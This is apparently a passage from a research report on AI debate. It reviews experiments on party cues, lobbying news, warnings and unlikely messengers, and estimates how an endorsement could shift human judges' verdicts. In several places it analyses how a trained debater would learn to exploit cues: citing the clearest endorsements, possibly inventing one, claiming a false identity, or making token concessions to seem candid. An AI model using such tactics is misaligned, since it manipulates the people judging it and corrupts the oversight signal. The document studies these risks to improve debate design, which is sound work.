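| Cohen | 28 to 79 students per study | Parties' positions on welfare | 1–2 paragraphs | 25–43% |
| Arceneaux | 1,126 adults | A candidate's party | 2–3 sentences | 17% or 27%, depending on the issue |
| Berinsky | 4,019 adults | Parties' positions on a military intervention | 1–3 sentences | 12–22% |
| Rahn | 162 students and other adults | Candidates' parties | 1–3 sentences on each of six issues | 7% |
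| Riggle and colleagues | 200 and 538 students | Candidates' parties | One line on each of six policies | 3% with one candidate, 10% with two |
| Tomz and van Houweling | 1,001 adults | Candidates' parties | Short phrases | 1.3–5.3% |

*Effects are percentages of the scale, except for Tomz and van Houweling, who measured a gain in vote share for candidates with ambiguous positions.*

Some of the gap comes from what the researchers compared. Cohen's 43% is the difference between students' responses when their party supported a plan and when it opposed the plan. When he compared a named party with no party, the shifts were between 19% and 33% of the scale. Similarly, Barber and Pope's Republicans moved by 8% or 12% when the question included Trump's position, and by about 20% when his position switched sides. If a debater adds an endorsement to an argument that had none, the effect should be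 closer to the smaller figures.

Most of the six studies also concern a candidate's party, which can tell a voter about many future decisions, while an endorsement of a permit bill concerns only one. Of the six, only Cohen and Berinsky varied parties' positions on a policy. Bullock did the same in his own later experiments, where reversing the cue moved opinion by 9% to 11%.

The amount of policy text doesn't explain the differences by itself, since Cohen's students read more about the policy than most of the other participants and their opinions moved the most. But comparing studies can't settle whether more information would weaken a given cue. The shortcut theory predicts that policy information, effortful thinking or both will change how much a cue matters. Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, describe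 the results of earlier tests as mixed and inconclusive.

Riggle and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of a party label may also depend on whether people are comparing candidates. When students read about one candidate, changing his party moved approval by 3% and changing his voting record moved it by 23%. When they read about two competing candidates, party moved approval by 10% and the voting record by only 1% or 2%. The judge in an AI debate also chooses between rivals, although they are answers rather than people.

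Party cues move opinion more on some issues than on others, even when researchers use identical methods. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, Tappin (2023) combined earlier data with a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimated that the choice of issue alone produces variation between one-third and two-thirds as large as the variation across published studies. An effect measured on welfare therefore poorly predicts the effect on data-centre permits, and a test of party cues in AI debate would need many questions to give a useful average.

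### Labels in ordinary news

All of these experiments used texts or questions that researchers wrote for the purpose. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, instead sampled 70 published news articles about political proposals and prepared two versions of each, one with its party cues and one without. In experiments on representative samples totalling 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion.

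Real articles often contain more information about the policy than experimental texts do, and their cues are subtler and more ambiguous. Either difference could weaken a cue's effect. Some readers may also have already known the parties' positions, so they would still have had that information after the cues were removed from the article. An endorsement would have more room to influence a judge who had never heard of the permit bill being debated.

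*Do voters follow?* reports similar evidence from a real policy debate, having surveyed Norwegians four times before, during and after their government's 2014 proposal to ban street begging. Party positions had a modest effect on voters' opinions as the proposal gained attention. When one party changed its position, voters did not automatically change theirs. Other events during those months could also have moved opinion, so this is weaker evidence of causation than Skytte's, but it shows how party influence works outside a ten-minute survey.

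### Three days later

Most survey experiments measure opinions within minutes of showing the cue. Tappin and Hewitt, in *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* (2021), measured them again after three days. For each of five issues, including foreign aid and a tax on online purchases, respondents saw either Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's opposing positions, with photographs, or no cue.

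The party cue initially moved opinion about half a point on a seven-point scale, or 8% of its range. Tappin and Hewitt had chosen issues on which earlier research found at least moderate effects, so this figure does not estimate the effect on an average issue. Among the 773 people who completed both surveys, 48% of the effect remained three days later, with a 95% interval from 10% to 84%.

People might have repeated their first answer because they remembered it. To test this, Tappin and Hewitt asked some respondents for their opinions only in the second survey. The effect was no weaker in this group. Tappin and Hewitt also cite an experiment by Alexander Coppock in which a smaller initial effect had disappeared after ten days. By contrast, in work by Coppock and colleagues, newspaper opinion pieces kept about half their effect for up to a month.

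A debate judge normally votes straight after reading, so a cue's full initial effect would enter the reward. Making her wait three days might weaken the cue's effect more than that of the arguments, if the effects of debate arguments last as well as those of opinion pieces. The interval around the estimate is so wide that waiting could remove nearly all of the cue's effect or very little of it. It would also make human verdicts even slower to collect.

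### From an opinion scale to a verdict

Party labels move opinion most when strong partisans read a short report on an unfamiliar proposal and are told that nearly all of one party supports it and nearly all of the other opposes it. A debate on data-centre permits could also involve an unfamiliar proposal and an explicit party cue. But its judges may not be strong partisans, and they would usually read more argument from both sides than Cohen's students did.

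A debate transcript is closer to Skytte's news articles in how much policy content it contains. His average could still understate the risk, because journalists don't choose party cues to persuade readers. A debater trained on verdicts would tend to choose the clearest endorsement available and put it where it worked best. If the party has taken no position, the debater has no endorsement as clear as a 95% vote to report, unless it invents one, which the opponent can expose.

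The most useful starting estimates of how far an endorsement from a judge's own party would move the judge are probably Tappin and Hewitt's 8% of the scale and Barber and Pope's 8% to 12%. Both measure the effect of adding an explicit cue, and neither sample was limited to committed partisans. But the respondents saw little or no argument about the policy, so the effect in a full debate could well be smaller.

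Even a small shift in opinion can change many verdicts if the debate is close. Suppose that, after reading the arguments, judges' support for permits follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points on the seven-point scale (an invented figure), and that each judge votes for permits if her support is above 4. Write m for the average support, s for the shift caused by an endorsement and Φ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The share voting for permits is then

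Φ((m + s − 4) / 1.5).

If average support is exactly 4, a half-point shift from the endorsement raises the share in favor from 50% to 63%, a gain of 13 percentage points. If the arguments have already raised average support to 5.5, the same shift raises the share from 84% to 91%, a gain of 7 points. Once both sides accept the tariff and the water table, their remaining disagreement over how much say a county should have may well leave judges near the middle, where a party label changes the most votes.

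## Experiments that add detailed information, counterarguments or warnings

The 8% to 12% estimates may be too high for a full debate, where the judge also reads arguments. Researchers have tested this by presenting a party's position alongside a long description of the policy, an argument for the other side, news of how the party reached its position, or a warning about following parties.

### What can happen when a cue meets an argument

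Suppose judges rate their support for the permit bill on a seven-point scale (the numbers here are invented). Judges who know only what the bill does average 4.0. Learning that their own party has endorsed it raises the average to 4.5. Reading an argument against it, with no mention of the party, lowers the average to 3.6. The average among judges who get both the endorsement and the argument depends on how the two interact:

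| Outcome | Average with both | What the endorsement adds for judges who have read the argument | What the argument takes away from judges who know of the endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument keeps its force beside the cue | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| The cue loses force | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The cue blocks the argument | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

When a counterargument weakens the effect of a party endorsement, it reduces support by more than it would without the endorsement, because it also cancels some of the support the endorsement had added.

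Blocking would be the worst of these for AI debate. An opponent could find the flaw in the case for permits and still not persuade a Republican judge who had heard about the endorsement. If the argument keeps its effect, the opponent can win, but it needs a stronger case than it would without the endorsement.

Researchers need all four groups of judges to tell the outcomes apart. If everyone in an experiment reads the same argument, a party cue may still change opinions, but researchers can't know whether it would have had a larger effect without the argument.

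### An article as long as a debate

John Bullock's 2011 experiments come closest to a debate in how much people read. His articles on changes to health coverage were about 630 words long, and the two debaters in Carro and colleagues' format can write up to 600 words in total. The first experiment had 2,473 partisans. Bullock varied both what the changes would do and which party supported them, so he could compare the influence of content and party within one experiment.

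Changing the policy moved opinion at least as much as reversing the parties' positions did (9% to 11% of the scale). Unlike Cohen's students, Bullock's readers responded to what the policy would do. The effect of content relative to party depends on how different the researcher makes the two versions of the policy. Comparing a small expansion of coverage with a small cut would show a weaker effect of content than comparing universal coverage with none. In a debate over two similar permit rules, party might therefore matter more than it did in Bullock's study.

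If Barber and Pope's results for Republicans are a guide, adding an endorsement to a debate that had none should have about half the effect of reversing the parties' positions. One endorsement in a debate-length text would then have an effect of around 5% of the scale, or 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

Bullock also measured how much his readers thought about the policy, since a party label might give people a reason to stop thinking about it. He found no sign that the labels had this effect.

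An experiment on news outlets gives some reason for caution. According to PsyPost's *How unexpected news angles help partisan readers spot misinformation* (2026), partisans put in very little mental effort when a story had the slant they expected from the site. They missed its false claims and mostly agreed with its author. They read more critically when a liberal story appeared on a conservative site. However, an outlet's slant is a different cue from a party's endorsement. The researchers also dropped everyone who misidentified the story's slant, so the sample excludes some of the least attentive readers. And unlike a debate judge, the readers had no opposing debater to point out the false claims.

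### Arguments against a party leader's position

In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether cues block arguments. Their September 2021 survey covered more than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden in 2020. Each respondent gave an opinion on 5 of 24 issues, including tariffs on Chinese imports, the estate tax and assisted suicide. Before answering, respondents saw their own leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither. The study used 48 arguments in all.

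One issue was whether the military should be allowed to waterboard suspected terrorists, which Trump had supported. The one-paragraph opposing argument cited a 2014 Senate report's conclusion that such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence. It ended with the line "America is better than that."

The leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the argument did. But the argument also changed opinions, and by a similar amount whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed with it. This pattern held across issues, demographic groups and kinds of leader cue. Rand and Tappin say in an essay for MIT that they had expected the cue to make people less receptive to the argument.

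Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, checked the analysis for the Institute for Replication. They reproduced the main results blind, and the results held up in several additional checks. This makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it doesn't show whether a new sample or new arguments would give the same results.

MIT Sloan's press release, *Research finds Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023), concludes that party cues work because they contain useful information, rather than through blind loyalty. The experiment can't quite establish that. A loyal Republican could read about the Senate report with an open mind, become less supportive of waterboarding, and still give an answer one point closer to Trump's than she otherwise would have. Such loyalty would not weaken the argument's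 effect. The results do count against partisan motivated reasoning, which would have weakened it.

The arguments also contained more than policy content. The researchers think they may have worked by appealing to values and identities other than party, and a line saying that America is better than certain things seems to do that. An opponent who replies to a party endorsement with only numbers might do less well.

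According to the press release, another limit of the 2023 experiment is that respondents saw the leader's position without the justifications and talking points that usually come with it in partisan media. An AI debater that reports an endorsement will also be arguing for the endorsed side, and can give the party's reasons in the next sentence. If those reasons help a judge explain away the opposing argument, the cue might start to block that argument. The experiment didn't test a cue combined with the party's reasons.

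A party leader is also an unusually strong source. *How interest groups influence public opinion* reports an experiment that attributed arguments about TTIP, a proposed trade deal between the European Union and the United States, to prominent business associations and citizen groups. Changing the group while keeping the argument the same made no statistically significant difference to approval of the deal. A chamber of commerce's endorsement of the permit bill may therefore be much easier for the opponent to counter than an endorsement from the judge's party.

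### Facts that do the label's job

In the 2023 experiment, people who had read an opposing argument still followed their leader. In two large experiments by Tappin and Mckay, however, factual details about a policy weakened the party cue. Some of the American adults who took part received these details, while others worked under conditions that demanded more mental effort, according to *Policy over party*, a summary from the NOMIS Foundation, which supports Mckay's research. The extra effort made no measurable difference.

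This evidence suggests that a debate organiser would do better to give judges the bill's text and the utility's tariff than to try the easier remedy of telling them to concentrate, take their time or write out their reasons. A judge who knows few facts about a bill can think about it for ten minutes and still have little to go on except who supports it. Effort may help more once she has a full transcript to think about.

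Information weakened the cue here, but arguments left it at full strength in the experiment with Trump and Biden voters. A possible explanation is that a party label helps people guess what kind of policy they are looking at, and a factual description can replace that guess. Most Trump voters already knew roughly what waterboarding was. The Senate report gave them a reason to oppose it, but didn't replace what they might have inferred from Trump's support.

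Chong and Mullinix (2019), in *Information and Issue Constraints on Party Cues*, offer evidence for this explanation. They proposed that people rely on a party cue when they can't tell whether a policy is liberal or conservative, and on the policy's details when they can. In their survey experiment, policy details outweighed party cues on policies people could easily classify. Adding information made the most difference on ambiguous policies, especially when it showed which values were at stake and which groups would gain or lose.

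One example of an ambiguous policy was the choice between raising money through a sales tax and through an income tax. According to a summary published by LSE (2019), Democrats supported whichever tax their party backed until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning they take a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people. After that, the party was less free to choose either side without losing supporters.

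The permit bill is probably ambiguous in the same way, since a Republican could see it as protection for landowners or as red tape. If so, the endorsement and a well-chosen fact could both influence her a lot. Telling her that other customers would pay for stranded power lines should weaken the endorsement's effect more than giving her three pages on cooling systems, because it tells her who gains and who loses.

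Even when policy details weaken the effect of a party cue, people may not be judging the policy on its merits. Tappin and McKay caution that some people may use the details to make an informed choice, while others search them for new signs of which positions fit their social group. For example, a Democrat can learn from the word "regressive" both who would pay more and that Democrats usually oppose this sort of tax. She relies less on the party's stated position whichever fact she uses, but she weighs what the tax would do only if she uses the first. An experiment could separate these two uses by giving people the tax bill for each income group without the word "regressive".

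The effect of information also varied by issue in Tappin and Mckay's experiments. Ferrari (2026), in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, cites work by Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard in which party cues kept influencing citizens who had a clear material stake in the policy. A judge whose own electricity bill could rise may still be swayed by a party's endorsement.

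### News that lobbyists shaped the position

An opponent can also attack the endorsement instead of the policy, as in the highway test. This separates judges who use their party's position as a shortcut from those who follow the party out of loyalty.

Robison (2021), in *Partisan influence in suspicious times*, ran a similar test at Leiden University. American partisans read a news report with arguments for and against a proposal to hand air traffic control to a private non-profit agency or change a state's sales and income taxes. Some saw no party positions. Others read that their own party supported the proposal and the other party opposed it. Another group read the same party positions and a suggestion that lobbying and donations explained their party's position, for instance that "companies that will benefit from the change made large contributions" to its legislators.

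Across the first three experiments, with about 5,000 people in total, the party's support raised approval of the proposal by 8 percent of the scale's range. The lobbying news cut this effect roughly in half. As the shortcut account predicts, people noticed when an endorsement was tainted, but they still followed it to some extent.

The 8 points also help estimate the effect of an endorsement in a debate, because Robison's readers, unlike most respondents in earlier cue experiments, had seen arguments on both sides. But his party cue was stronger than a one-sentence endorsement, since it described nearly all legislators as voting with their party and also attributed the arguments to the parties.

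Robison then asked whether it matters who did the lobbying. If people were using the party to work out whether a policy suited them, Democrats should have found it reassuring that labour unions had pushed for it, and Republicans that companies had. His third experiment varied the lobbyist:

| Who lobbied the party | Fall in the party's influence on Democrats | Fall in the party's influence on Republicans |
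|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4, not significant | 12 |
| Labour unions | 5 | 8 |
| Interest groups | 6 | 3, not significant |

*Percentage points of the approval scale.*

Lobbying by a friendly group also reduced support, most of all among Republicans who heard about lobbying by companies. The effects were similar whether the party's position was typical or unusual for it. People who read about the lobbying expected the policy to do about as much good as did people who saw only the party's position. They seem to have withdrawn their support because they disliked how the party reached its decision.

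In an AI debate, an opponent that can show how the state party came to endorse the permit bill has a usable reply. That reply is sometimes informative, but it can also discredit an endorsement that was good evidence. Almost every party receives money from someone with an interest in a large bill, so an opponent could raise this in nearly every debate, and the judge would learn little from it. A debater could also protect its endorsement in advance by saying that the party had consulted experts and the public. In two of the experiments, reading this generally made people follow the party more.

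The result did not clearly hold up when Robison repeated the tax experiment with about 1,000 people in September 2020. The party's support raised approval by 12 points without the lobbying news and by 10 points with it, and the difference was not significant. When all four experiments are pooled, the effect is still smaller with the news (4 points) than without it (8 points).

### Warning judges about their own party

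A debate organiser who cannot control what debaters write could still warn the judge. Ferrari tested such a warning on 798 Americans, using four familiar policies, such as a higher minimum wage and checks on gun owners, and four obscure ones, such as electronic filing systems for government agencies. People were unlikely to know where the parties stood on the obscure policies.

Everyone read an introduction that included the request "Please think carefully about them." Some people also read that each party in Congress, including their own, sometimes supports policies that many of its voters would reject after careful thought. Everyone then said whether they supported each policy. Depending on random assignment, the question gave no party positions, listed Republicans as supporting the policy and Democrats as opposing it, or listed the reverse.

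Without the warning, learning that Republicans were in favour raised Republicans' support by 30.4 percentage points, despite the request to think carefully. The warning reduced this increase by 13.8 points (95% interval 2.6 to 24.9). The same cue lowered Democrats' support by 20.2 points, and the warning reduced the drop by 6 points, though this was only marginally significant. When respondents were told that Democrats were in favour and Republicans opposed, the warning made no significant difference to either party's voters.

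Ferrari could not explain this asymmetry. About 85% of Democrats already supported the policies when they saw no cue, so Democratic endorsements had little room to raise their support, but this does not explain the Republicans' responses. In both parties, people who read the warning became less confident that they could infer a policy's content from its supporters, so they had taken the warning in. Many apparently accepted that endorsements are unreliable but kept following them.

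If warnings really do weaken endorsements by Republicans but not those by Democrats, they could bias debates in which each side cites a party towards the side that Democrats support. The difference may also be due to chance, since the experiment had only 798 participants and the result was significant for only one of the eight policies taken separately. An organiser would need to test a warning with both parties on both sides of the question before using it.

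A warning also has a drawback that the experiment could not measure. It discourages people from following their party but doesn't help them tell whether an endorsement is well founded. A judge whose party rarely backs a bad bill has good reason to move towards its position, and a successful warning would stop her from doing so. Ferrari described each policy in only a line or two, so people who ignored the party label had little else to go on. Combining the warning with a full debate might work better, because the judge would have arguments to use instead.

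### How much of the endorsement is left

Since arguments still influence judges when a cue is present, a strong opponent can usually outweigh an endorsement unless the debate is close. Suppose the arguments alone leave average support for permits at 3.8 on the seven-point scale, slightly below the midpoint, with the same spread of 1.5 points as before. About 45% of judges would vote for permits. If an endorsement adds the 0.3 points estimated from Bullock's experiments, the average rises to 4.1 and the share to 53%, even though no judge has ignored an argument.

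News of lobbying and warnings about party bias each removed about half of a cue's effect where they worked. Halving the endorsement's effect here would leave the average at 3.95 and the share in favour at 49%, so permits would narrowly lose, as they would have without any endorsement.

Reducing the effect of an endorsement helps less in training than in a single verdict. In this example, an endorsement raises a debater's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, or by 4 if a warning or a reply halves its effect. Because citing endorsements would still help the debater win, it would still learn to cite them, though more slowly.

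A debater with a 100-word limit has to weigh an endorsement against what else it could say in the same space. Among Trump and Biden voters, a leader's position often moved opinion more than a whole paragraph of argument, so an endorsement is hard to beat if the judge shares the leader's party. With a mixed group of judges, it may be a poor use of the space. *Endorsements vs. information* reports experiments on COVID-19 messages in which partisan endorsers often reduced people's intention to get vaccinated, and Donald Trump's endorsement polarised them. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often had positive effects and rarely polarised people. A debater that doesn't know the judge's party may therefore win more often by adding another fact about who pays for the power lines.

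## Experiments on messengers who share the listener's identity or speak against their own side

A debater that doesn't know the judge's party can also look for a speaker whom judges of both parties would believe. Suppose Republicans in the state usually oppose new rules for business, and the debater quotes a Republican county commissioner who supports the permit bill. A Republican judge could trust him because he shares her party or because he is breaking with it, while a Democratic judge would have only the second reason.

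Separating these reasons requires an experiment that shows the commissioner to Democrats as well as Republicans. If people mainly trust their own side, Democrats should find a Democratic supporter of the bill more convincing than a Republican one. If people instead respond to speakers who break with their own party, Democrats should find the Republican more convincing.

### Why surprising advice can be worth more

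Calvert's model of biased advisers gives a reason to value an unlikely messenger. According to the summary in Berinsky's *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015), a biased adviser's rejection of a policy that everyone expected him to favour may be enough to reverse the listener's own preference.

Suppose the judge sees only a 20% chance that the permit bill would serve her, and she can consult one of two people (the rates are invented). An engineer with no stake in the matter backs 80% of the bills that would serve her and 20% of those that wouldn't. A data-centre developer who dislikes permits backs 30% and 3%. Bayes' rule gives these beliefs after she hears from one of them:

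| Adviser | If he backs the bill | If he opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Developer | 0.71 | 0.15 |

The developer's support changes her mind, but the engineer's leaves her undecided. The developer would back only about 8 bills in 100, so she learns little from his opposition and can't count on getting his support.

The judge's party doesn't enter this calculation, so a Republican and a Democrat who start from the same belief and agree about the developer's habits should react to him in the same way. But the calculation does require the developer to know something about the bill's effects that the judge doesn't. If the remaining dispute is over how much say a county should have, he has no such knowledge to offer, and she might reasonably prefer advice from someone who shares her values.

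### Generous Republicans and strict Democrats

Both effects appear in the first of Cohen's welfare experiments. Students mostly followed their own party, but they also rated a plan higher when its backers took a position unusual for their party, which Cohen had not predicted. When Republicans backed the plan, students rated the generous version 4.94 on average and the stringent version 3.70, and this pattern held for both liberals and conservatives. When Democrats backed it, students rated the stringent version higher, 4.59 against 3.88, although that difference was only marginally significant.

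Surprise therefore mattered, but at most about half as much as switching the parties did. Cohen offers three possible explanations. People may prefer moderates to extremists, they may think harder about a message that violates their expectations, or they may trust speakers who go against their own bias. Only the last matches Calvert's reasoning. If students simply liked moderates, a Republican who backed a generous plan would have gained their approval without giving them evidence that the plan was good.

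### A Republican senator on "death panels"

Berinsky tested unlikely messengers on a real rumour. In 2009, opponents of Barack Obama's health care reform claimed that it would set up "death panels" to decide which patients deserved care. The proposal actually allowed Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to pay doctors for voluntary counselling about end-of-life care.

In May 2010, Berinsky surveyed 1,701 American adults. A control group read nothing, and the others read a news story containing the rumour. One version of the story ended there, while another went on to a correction citing non-partisan groups such as the American Medical Association. Two longer versions added a denial, one by John Isakson, a Republican senator, and the other by Earl Blumenauer, a Democratic congressman. Respondents then said whether they thought the reform required elderly patients to discuss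 options including euthanasia with government officials.

Of those who read only the rumour, 45% rejected it, compared with 57% of those who also read the non-partisan correction, 58% with the Republican added and 54% with the Democrat added. The three corrections did not differ significantly in their effect, so there is no evidence in the full sample that the messenger mattered.

The result was more favourable among the 55% of respondents who passed two attention checks. Of these, 69% rejected the rumour after the Republican's denial, compared with 60% after either of the other corrections. Berinsky argues that careless readers would miss a difference in the last lines of a story, and a debate judge is presumably more like his attentive readers. But even in this group, the difference between the Republican and the Democrat was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

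The *Appendices for Rumors and Health Care Reform* break the attentive group down by party and report a second question, on whether the reform created death panels:

| Respondents and rumour | Non-partisan correction only | Democrat added | Republican added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, euthanasia | 68% | 78% | 85% |
| Republicans, euthanasia | 39% | 49% | 61% |
| Democrats, death panels | 74% | 67% | 86% |
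| Republicans, death panels | 33% | 44% | 44% |

*Share of attentive respondents who rejected each rumour.*

On both questions, more Democrats rejected the rumour after hearing from the Republican than after hearing from a member of their own party, which trust in one's own group can't explain. However, each cell contains only about 70 people, and for Democrats the difference between the two politicians was significant only on the death-panel question. Republicans responded better to their own senator on one question and equally to both politicians on the other.

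The two versions also differed in more than the speaker's party, because only the Republican version told readers that Isakson and two other Republicans had co-sponsored a similar proposal in the previous Congress. He was breaking with prominent Republicans, but he was also defending his own idea, which makes him a less unlikely messenger than his party label suggests.

A debate judge's decision is more like supporting or opposing the reform than like believing or rejecting a rumour about it. Among attentive respondents, 48% supported the reform after the Republican's denial and 37% after the Democrat's, a significant difference. But 51% of those who had read nothing supported it, so the Republican's denial at best undid the damage from the rumour.

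The denial's effect had mostly faded when Berinsky interviewed 699 of the attentive respondents again about a week later. Among those who had read the Republican's denial, the share rejecting the euthanasia rumour had fallen from 68% to 58%, almost the same as in the control group (57%).

In another survey that July, the Republican correction had no immediate effect when it followed the rumour, with 47% of people rejecting the rumour, the same share as in the control group. When the story included the correction but not the rumour, 56% rejected it, though the difference was not significant. Berinsky suspects that repeating a false claim makes it familiar and so easier to believe. His October study of 1,000 people complicates this explanation, since the rumour and correction together produced slightly more rejection (60%) than the correction alone (54%). A debater answering an opponent can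 rarely keep the false claim from the judge, who has already read it.

Corrections may backfire with some listeners. Sarah Palin had popularised the phrase "death panel", and Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel (2013) found that correcting the same rumour made her politically knowledgeable supporters more likely to believe it.

### Republicans on climate science

Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs varied the speaker more cleanly in an experiment they describe in *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018), an article for the political science blog The Monkey Cage. They recruited 1,338 people online, who all read a short article in which a Republican politician disputed the scientific consensus on climate change. Some then read a correction attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians.

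Republicans and independents were most likely to accept the correction when it came from Republicans. Republican messengers' advantage over scientists was largest, at 15%, on the question of whether climate change is serious. Democrats also agreed more with climate science after a correction from Republicans than after one from Democrats. Democrats had responded the same way to corrections of the death-panel rumour. Only about a fifth of the sample was Republican, so the estimates for Republican listeners are based on few people.

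Benegal and Scruggs think the political risk of speaking out may explain the result. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary in 2010 after he called for action on climate change. A listener who knows that politicians risk their seats this way has reason to think they mean what they say. In UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, the researchers add that such statements are more surprising. The experiment did not vary the risk, so it can't show whether people gave the speakers credit for taking it or just paid more attention to something unusual.

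Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021) had less success with partisan messengers, as they report in *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*. They also point out that climate studies often fail to isolate the effect of telling people about a scientific consensus. Benegal and Scruggs avoid this problem when they compare speakers with each other, but not when they compare people who saw a correction with people who saw none, because the second group read nothing about the consensus.

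### Two experts with their values on display

In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) came closer to the situation of a debate judge, who hears from both sides at once. They asked 1,538 American adults about vaccinating all girls against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Most participants read two short arguments side by side, one for vaccination and one against.

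The researchers had already scored each person on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. They expected hierarchical individualists to see the most risk in the vaccine and egalitarian communitarians to see the least. For 1,032 people, each argument appeared under the photograph and book titles of an invented professor, assigned at random. One professor's books included *The War on American Manhood*, and another's included *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*.

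| What people read | Gap in perceived risk between the two groups |
|---|---|
| No arguments | 0.16 |
| Arguments without named speakers | 0.57 |
| Each group's own expert takes the side the group tends to favour | 0.83 |
| Each group's own expert takes the opposite side | 0.16 |
| Both experts are equally close to the listener's values | 0.50 |

*Points on a scale from 1 to 4. All the figures are estimates from statistical models.*

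Although participants had read an argument on each side, each group's view of the risk moved by about a third of a point, or 11% of the scale's range, when the experts switched sides. Reversing the parties' positions in Bullock's experiments had an effect of similar size.

The result doesn't separate the effect of shared identity from the effect of surprise. When a hierarchical individualist hears an expert who shares her values defend the vaccine, that expert is both a member of her own group and an unlikely messenger. The statistical model measured only how close each expert's values were to the listener's, so the whole change appears as an effect of shared values. A better test could use the same data to check whether egalitarians gave extra weight to a hierarchical expert who defended the vaccine.

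Kahan and colleagues advise against staging debates with unexpected speakers. People who suspect manipulation may conclude that the position they already disliked is the weaker one. In 2007, Rick Perry, the conservative Republican governor of Texas, ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls. He looked like an unlikely messenger until people learned that the vaccine's manufacturer, Merck, had contributed to his re-election campaign. The legislature overturned his order.

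They suggest putting speakers with a variety of values on both sides, as in the last row of the table. In the permit debate, each debater could quote a Republican and a Democrat who really hold its position. The judge's loyalties would then give her less reason to favour one side, although the estimates suggest a substantial gap between groups would remain.

### Republican leaders on COVID-19 vaccines

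In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Sophia Pink and colleagues tested endorsements of COVID-19 vaccines on 1,480 Republicans. Some saw endorsements from prominent Republicans, including a video of a speech by Donald Trump. Others saw an endorsement from the Democratic Party or neutral material. Among the unvaccinated, intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7% higher with the Republican endorsement than with the neutral material, and 7.0% higher than with the Democratic one. The Democratic endorsement also made Republicans less willing to encourage other people to get vaccinated.

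The researchers' mediation analysis attributed the effect of Republican endorsements to how much respondents thought Republican politicians would want them to get vaccinated. James Druckman, one of the researchers, said in Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans* (2021) that respondents followed Republican cues "because they would do what they were told." That sounds more like loyalty than learning about the vaccine, though mediation analysis relies on correlations. A Republican who endorsed the vaccine to doubters in his own party might also have seemed like an unlikely messenger, but without Democratic respondents the researchers couldn't test whether surprise was enough to produce the effect.

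In *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021) showed 387 unvaccinated Trump voters a video of either Trump endorsing the vaccine or an expert presenting facts about it. Those who watched Trump were 85% more likely, in relative terms, than a control group to say they would get vaccinated rather than that they wouldn't.

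*Endorsements vs. information* tested several endorsers on nearly 15,000 people in October 2020. Trump's endorsement raised Republicans' intentions to get vaccinated and lowered Democrats', as expected if people listen to their own side and distrust the other. This result may not count against Calvert's reasoning, because Trump, as president weeks before an election, had an obvious interest in promoting a vaccine, and his support for it was no surprise.

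Endorsements from the listener's own party did not always help either. By April 2021, endorsements from Barack Obama and Joe Biden reduced intentions to get vaccinated among unvaccinated Democrats as well as unvaccinated Republicans. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated may have had weak ties to the party or taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

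These studies all measured what people said they would do, but Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, measured vaccinations. In October 2021, they spent almost $100,000 showing a 27-second YouTube advertisement in 1,014 randomly chosen counties with low vaccination rates. The advertisement used clips of Trump recommending the vaccine on Fox News and reached about 6 million people.

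The researchers estimate that the campaign led to 103 additional vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 in total. The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 79, and is significant only by a lenient one-sided test (p = 0.097). A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.19. When the researchers analysed vaccination rates and gave larger counties more weight, the effect was not significant even by the one-sided test.

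The effect was also weaker in the counties where Trump had the most support. One might expect a stronger effect there if people were simply following a leader they identified with, although those still unvaccinated in these counties may have been harder to persuade. The campaign had no second advertisement with a different speaker, so any increase could have come from the reminder to get vaccinated rather than from Trump.

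### A messenger with nothing to lose

A language model debater that writes "I normally side with business, but even I support permits" has no record of siding with business and faces no penalty for defecting, such as losing a primary. As in Lupia and McCubbins's model, an assigned debater's word alone should leave the judge's estimate at its starting value of 0.20.

A judge might be persuaded by a debater's claimed identity even if it is invented. The professors in Kahan and colleagues' experiment were fictional, and people still responded to their apparent values. AI accounts posing as people online have also invented identities. The opposing debater can reply that a language model has no side of its own to speak against, but this works only if the judge knows she is reading a language model's argument, as she would in an AI debate.

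A debater can speak against its own interest by conceding a point. If the side arguing for permits admits that some jobs would move to the next state, the admission could make it lose the debate, so the judge has some reason to believe the admission. Training may weaken this signal, because a debater that wins more often when it looks candid will learn to concede points that barely matter. The judge will then have to work out which concessions actually weaken the debater's case.

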